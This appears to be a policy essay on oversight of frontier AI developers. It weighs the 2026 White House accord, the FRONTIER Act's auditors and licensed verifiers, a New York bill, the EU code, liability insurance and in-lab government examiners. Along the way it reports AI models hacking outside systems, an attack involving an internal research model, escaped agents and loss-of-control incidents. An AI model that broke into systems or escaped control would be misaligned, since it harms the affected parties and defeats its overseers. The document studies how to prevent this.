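President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would "self-police", with internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

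Each company made four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the signed document:

- Internal controls will monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
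- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee all of this and receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

The controls have to cover training as well as deployment, so they should apply to internal research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is loose enough that Anthropic could arguably name METR.

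The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By the time of that meeting, the White House was naming SpaceX instead of xAI as the signatory.

| Deadline | Commitment | Closest part of a compliance program |
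|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Compliance testing and internal audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside monitor or assessor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Plan for reducing the company's main risks |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Written policies and procedures |
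| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | Board oversight |

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before minimum standards for the controls are due, so an auditor who starts work on 1 January may have no agreed standards to test against. The directors are supposed to hold their first review by the day the standards are due, but they will probably have no findings from the auditor by then, since a corporate monitor's first report can take six months. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" hold this meeting.

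The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. The December statement describes it as monitoring "model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. An accounting firm could do much of the work of assessing controls but very little model testing.

### What the accord leaves out

In large companies, business staff usually run the internal controls, a risk or compliance team supervises them, and internal auditors examine both and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that such auditors could give an AI company's directors a more accurate picture of its risks and give whistleblowers someone to contact.

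The accord's internal team could play this role, since the board committee is to receive its reports. But the four commitments don't specify who appoints the team's head, sets that person's pay or can fire them, and prosecutors treat such details as evidence of whether compliance staff have real authority. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published the day the companies signed, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger but had no way to make executives act on it. The accord has nothing like the job protection that the FTC's 2019 order gave Facebook's privacy compliance officers.

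The companies have no common standard either. They agreed to meet regularly to develop one, but the minimum standards due in January are internal, so there could be six versions. Suppose one company requires staff to stop an escaped agent within 30 minutes and another allows 24 hours. Auditors could find that both meet their own standard 95 percent of the time, and readers couldn't tell from those results that one company was much safer.

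Stan points out that the auditor also has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and spend most of 2027 negotiating what the auditor may examine. The commitments don't require the company to publish the findings or hand over records it would rather withhold.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. The task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which may worry a company that wants government contracts. State law may matter more. California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how it controlled its tests, and a company that advertises an independent audit it never allowed could face a similar claim. The accord thus has some indirect legal weight, but only where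 a company has made a specific public statement that somebody can disprove.

The signatories disagree with the White House about how much they have done. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves room for later laws or regulations, and one proposal was already in Congress when the companies signed.

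### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and in September it showed the bill still in committee in the House.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license auditors. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. Duties grow with the size of the company, and each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

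| Group | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Retain a licensed organization to keep assessing its safeguards |

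The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

The bill covers models that a company uses only internally, and it defines a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53 does. A developer would have 72 hours to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that most of its 80 or more incidents weren't reportable.

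### The yearly audit

The auditor of a large developer would check whether the company follows its own framework, which Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. The company would have to give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems needed for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The company could require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and take no copies.

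The auditor would report any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them. The report would also contain an assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. This assessment closely resembles the Justice Department's second question about compliance programs. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

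The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the company could not make the fee depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. These rules do less to stop an auditor from being lenient so that the company will hire it again the next year for another fixed fee.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The largest companies would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess AI developers. The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its rules, while the IVO would judge whether those rules and the company's safeguards are good enough.

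The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh these risks.

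That test will be hard to apply. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits this year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes only if the chance of disaster is below one in 50. One IVO might put the chance at one in 1,000 and another at one in 20, and neither could prove the other wrong about something that has never happened. The result would therefore depend largely on which IVO the developer hired.

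IVOs would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The bill doesn't forbid informal drafts, but a company would have less chance to soften the findings than it would with a monitor. The company would have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether the response is adequate.

If an IVO decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, for example because a model had gained new capabilities, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after an incident or to check an earlier finding.

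The access rules are similar to those for the yearly audit, except that security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored". If the company limited what the IVO could see, the IVO would have to say so in its report. But the access clause doesn't mention attorney-client privilege, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to override it. A developer could therefore try to withhold its risk assessment as Apple did.

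### Enforcement, secrecy and timing

An IVO could recommend changes but not order them. A company that refused access, failed to respond to a report or misled the government about its response could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year of refusal could therefore bring a penalty of up to $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company just above the threshold, with $5 billion in revenue over three years. Rejecting a recommendation would not in itself bring such a penalty unless later regulations required the recommended change.

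If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal possible only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. These powers are much stronger than a monitor's, but they would not apply if an IVO concluded that a company's safeguards were poor and could not show that a catastrophe was close. The company could then publish the criticism and carry on.

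Outsiders would see more of an IVO's work than they usually see of a monitor's, because the company would have to publish a redacted version of each IVO report and explain what it had removed. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seemed too broad. But under the bill, the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to material the Under Secretary receives, so neither reporters nor anyone else could bring a case like the one over HSBC's report.

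IVOs would also have unusual legal protection. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But this protection removes one reason for an IVO to be careful, and leaves the possible loss of its license as the main remaining reason.

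The IVO system could take about two years to produce its first report. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. Even if the first license were issued that day, developers would have another year to retain an IVO, and the first report could arrive as late as December 2028. At the rate METR measured, the time horizons of AI models would double six or seven times in those two years.

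The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53 as one of the laws they aim to displace. California could presumably continue its suit against OpenAI under nuisance and unfair competition law, since the bill preserves laws of general application.

### New York's bill and the European code

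Six days after Obernolte introduced his bill, members of the New York State Assembly introduced *A. 11636* (2026), which would require large frontier developers to hire a third-party verifier every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it would have to choose one that the state had accredited.

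To get accredited, a verifier would need expertise in both corporate compliance and frontier model safety. The Justice Department seldom needed anyone with expertise in model safety, and METR's October review had nobody with expertise in compliance. A team with both could trace an alarm from the model that triggered it to any manager who ignored it.

The New York verifier would also point out where a framework is too vague to check, which might have prevented OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. It would compare the company's public statements with what it found, directly testing for the kind of gap METR noticed between the public and internal versions of Anthropic's risk report. The verifier would publish a summary, so the company wouldn't control the first account of the results. But the bill doesn't require the verifier to judge whether the framework is any good, and the FRONTIER Act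 would override the bill.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a different approach. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to test those models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent tests if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The evaluators examine the model, so they could find a dangerous capability without learning whether the company follows its own rules.

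### The case for competing verifiers

The idea of IVOs is older than the FRONTIER Act. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces it to Gillian Hadfield, who proposed that governments license private regulators and make AI companies pay for their oversight, and to Dean Ball, who compares his version to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies building it and can't rewrite rules fast enough. They say private verifiers would stay closer to the technology and that competition would push them to improve their methods.

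Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and companies can choose to seek certification from independent verification organizations (IVOs) in return for "a trusted signal" and more legal certainty. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this year. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs and weaker legal benefits. The FRONTIER Act goes further by making IVOs compulsory for the largest developers.

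*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom article in the Washington Examiner, calls independent verification a "crash test" of products, as opposed to an audit of whether a company kept its word. This is a good reason to want more than a compliance review. But the description is incomplete, because the FRONTIER Act would also have IVOs assess a company's governance, and a product test can't show whether managers listen to their safety staff.

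An August commentary in Fortune (2026) defends the bill by pointing to aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where the company doesn't have the final say. Government agencies approve aircraft and medicines, but a company hires and pays the accountants who audit its books. Of the three examples, the accountants are the closest to an IVO. Boeing was also able to deceive the FAA even though the agency is independent.

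AI Frontiers objects that a developer would typically choose and pay its own IVO. If one of eight licensed firms tells a client that its next model needs four more months of safety work, the client can switch to one of the other seven, and those firms will all know why it switched. Competition might then reward speed and leniency as much as skill. Facebook's experience with its assessor, PwC, is a warning, although PwC's narrow assignment was as much to blame as the fact that Facebook paid it.

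The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and an IVO could lose its license if the models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. That threat is weak by itself, because catastrophes are rare and a careless IVO could approve bad safeguards for years before anyone found out. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments is more promising. If a second IVO repeated one assessment in five without seeing the original, the government could learn which IVOs were missing problems without waiting for a disaster. The government could also assign IVOs to companies and pay them from a common fund, which would remove most of the conflict of interest while keeping several IVOs in business. Neither the repeat assessments nor this arrangement would happen automatically under the bill.

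### The case for liability insurance

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group that republished the article, has made related arguments. Its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know best how to reduce risk cheaply.

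An insurer has its own money at stake. Suppose it covers a developer for $10 billion and puts the chance of a full claim at one in 200 a year. Its expected loss is $50 million a year. Better containment that halved the chance would save the insurer an expected $25 million a year, and it could offer the developer part of that as a discount. An IVO that approved the same developer would not pay for the damage, and under the FRONTIER Act most victims couldn't sue the IVO.

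Insurance can make people careless, because someone else will pay for the damage, but LawAI argues that it can also correct weak incentives. In its fire insurance example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that protection, so it has more reason to encourage fireproofing. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for containment research that no single developer would fund.

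The main difficulty is that insurers don't yet know how to price AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how the customers manage them, or whether the controls they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers still lacked the means of verification they needed to make customers safer. Tech Policy Press cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said people see the technology as too much of a "black box".

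Those insurers mostly deal with the many businesses that use AI. Under a compulsory scheme for a handful of frontier developers, inspection would be easier, since the law could require each developer to open its records to its insurer. The insurer would need people who can test models, and would probably hire the same kind of firm that wants to become an IVO. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now promotes independent audits, told Fortune (2026) that big customers might also demand such audits. An evaluator working for an insurer or a customer would at least have a client that loses money if the evaluator is too generous.

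Insurance still can't deal with the largest risks. Under the $10 billion policy, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to spend more to prevent the bigger disaster. A premium is also a poor measure of a danger that has never led to a claim. Compulsory insurance could improve how developers manage accidents like the Hugging Face attack, but someone other than the insurer would have to judge whether a model might cause a far larger accident.

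### Government supervisors and evaluators inside labs

The government could do that job itself by stationing examiners inside AI developers, as it does at the largest banks. The examiners could watch a training run as it happened and ask about an outage the next morning. A developer couldn't replace them with more lenient ones, and a regulator would back them, as one backed Standard Chartered's monitor.

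Supporters of IVOs doubt that the government could recruit enough experts, since the developers pay far more and know their own systems better. Supervision has a mixed record even when experts are available. Regulators knew about problems at HSBC and Boeing for years and didn't get them fixed. Politics is another danger, because the administration that would appoint AI examiners has told the companies to police themselves and ended several corporate monitorships early.

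The staff shortage is easier to solve, because examiners could hire specialist firms to run technical tests and still make the decisions themselves. Political pressure is harder to prevent, but sending the findings to more than one authority would help. The FRONTIER Act does this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue over violations. A federal official who wanted to protect a developer would then have to consider that California might act on the same report.

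In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would provide for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a company can notice things that never reach a written report. At Anthropic, gathering transcripts for METR led staff to discover a break-in that their earlier search had missed.

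Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may come to share its assumptions. SE Gyges makes a version of this complaint about METR. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce the problem, though each evaluator would have to learn a new company's systems. It would also help if someone other than the developer paid them and decided when they left. METR might now have to choose between publishing a serious criticism and keeping its desks at Anthropic, a choice evaluators would not face if the law let only a regulator remove them.
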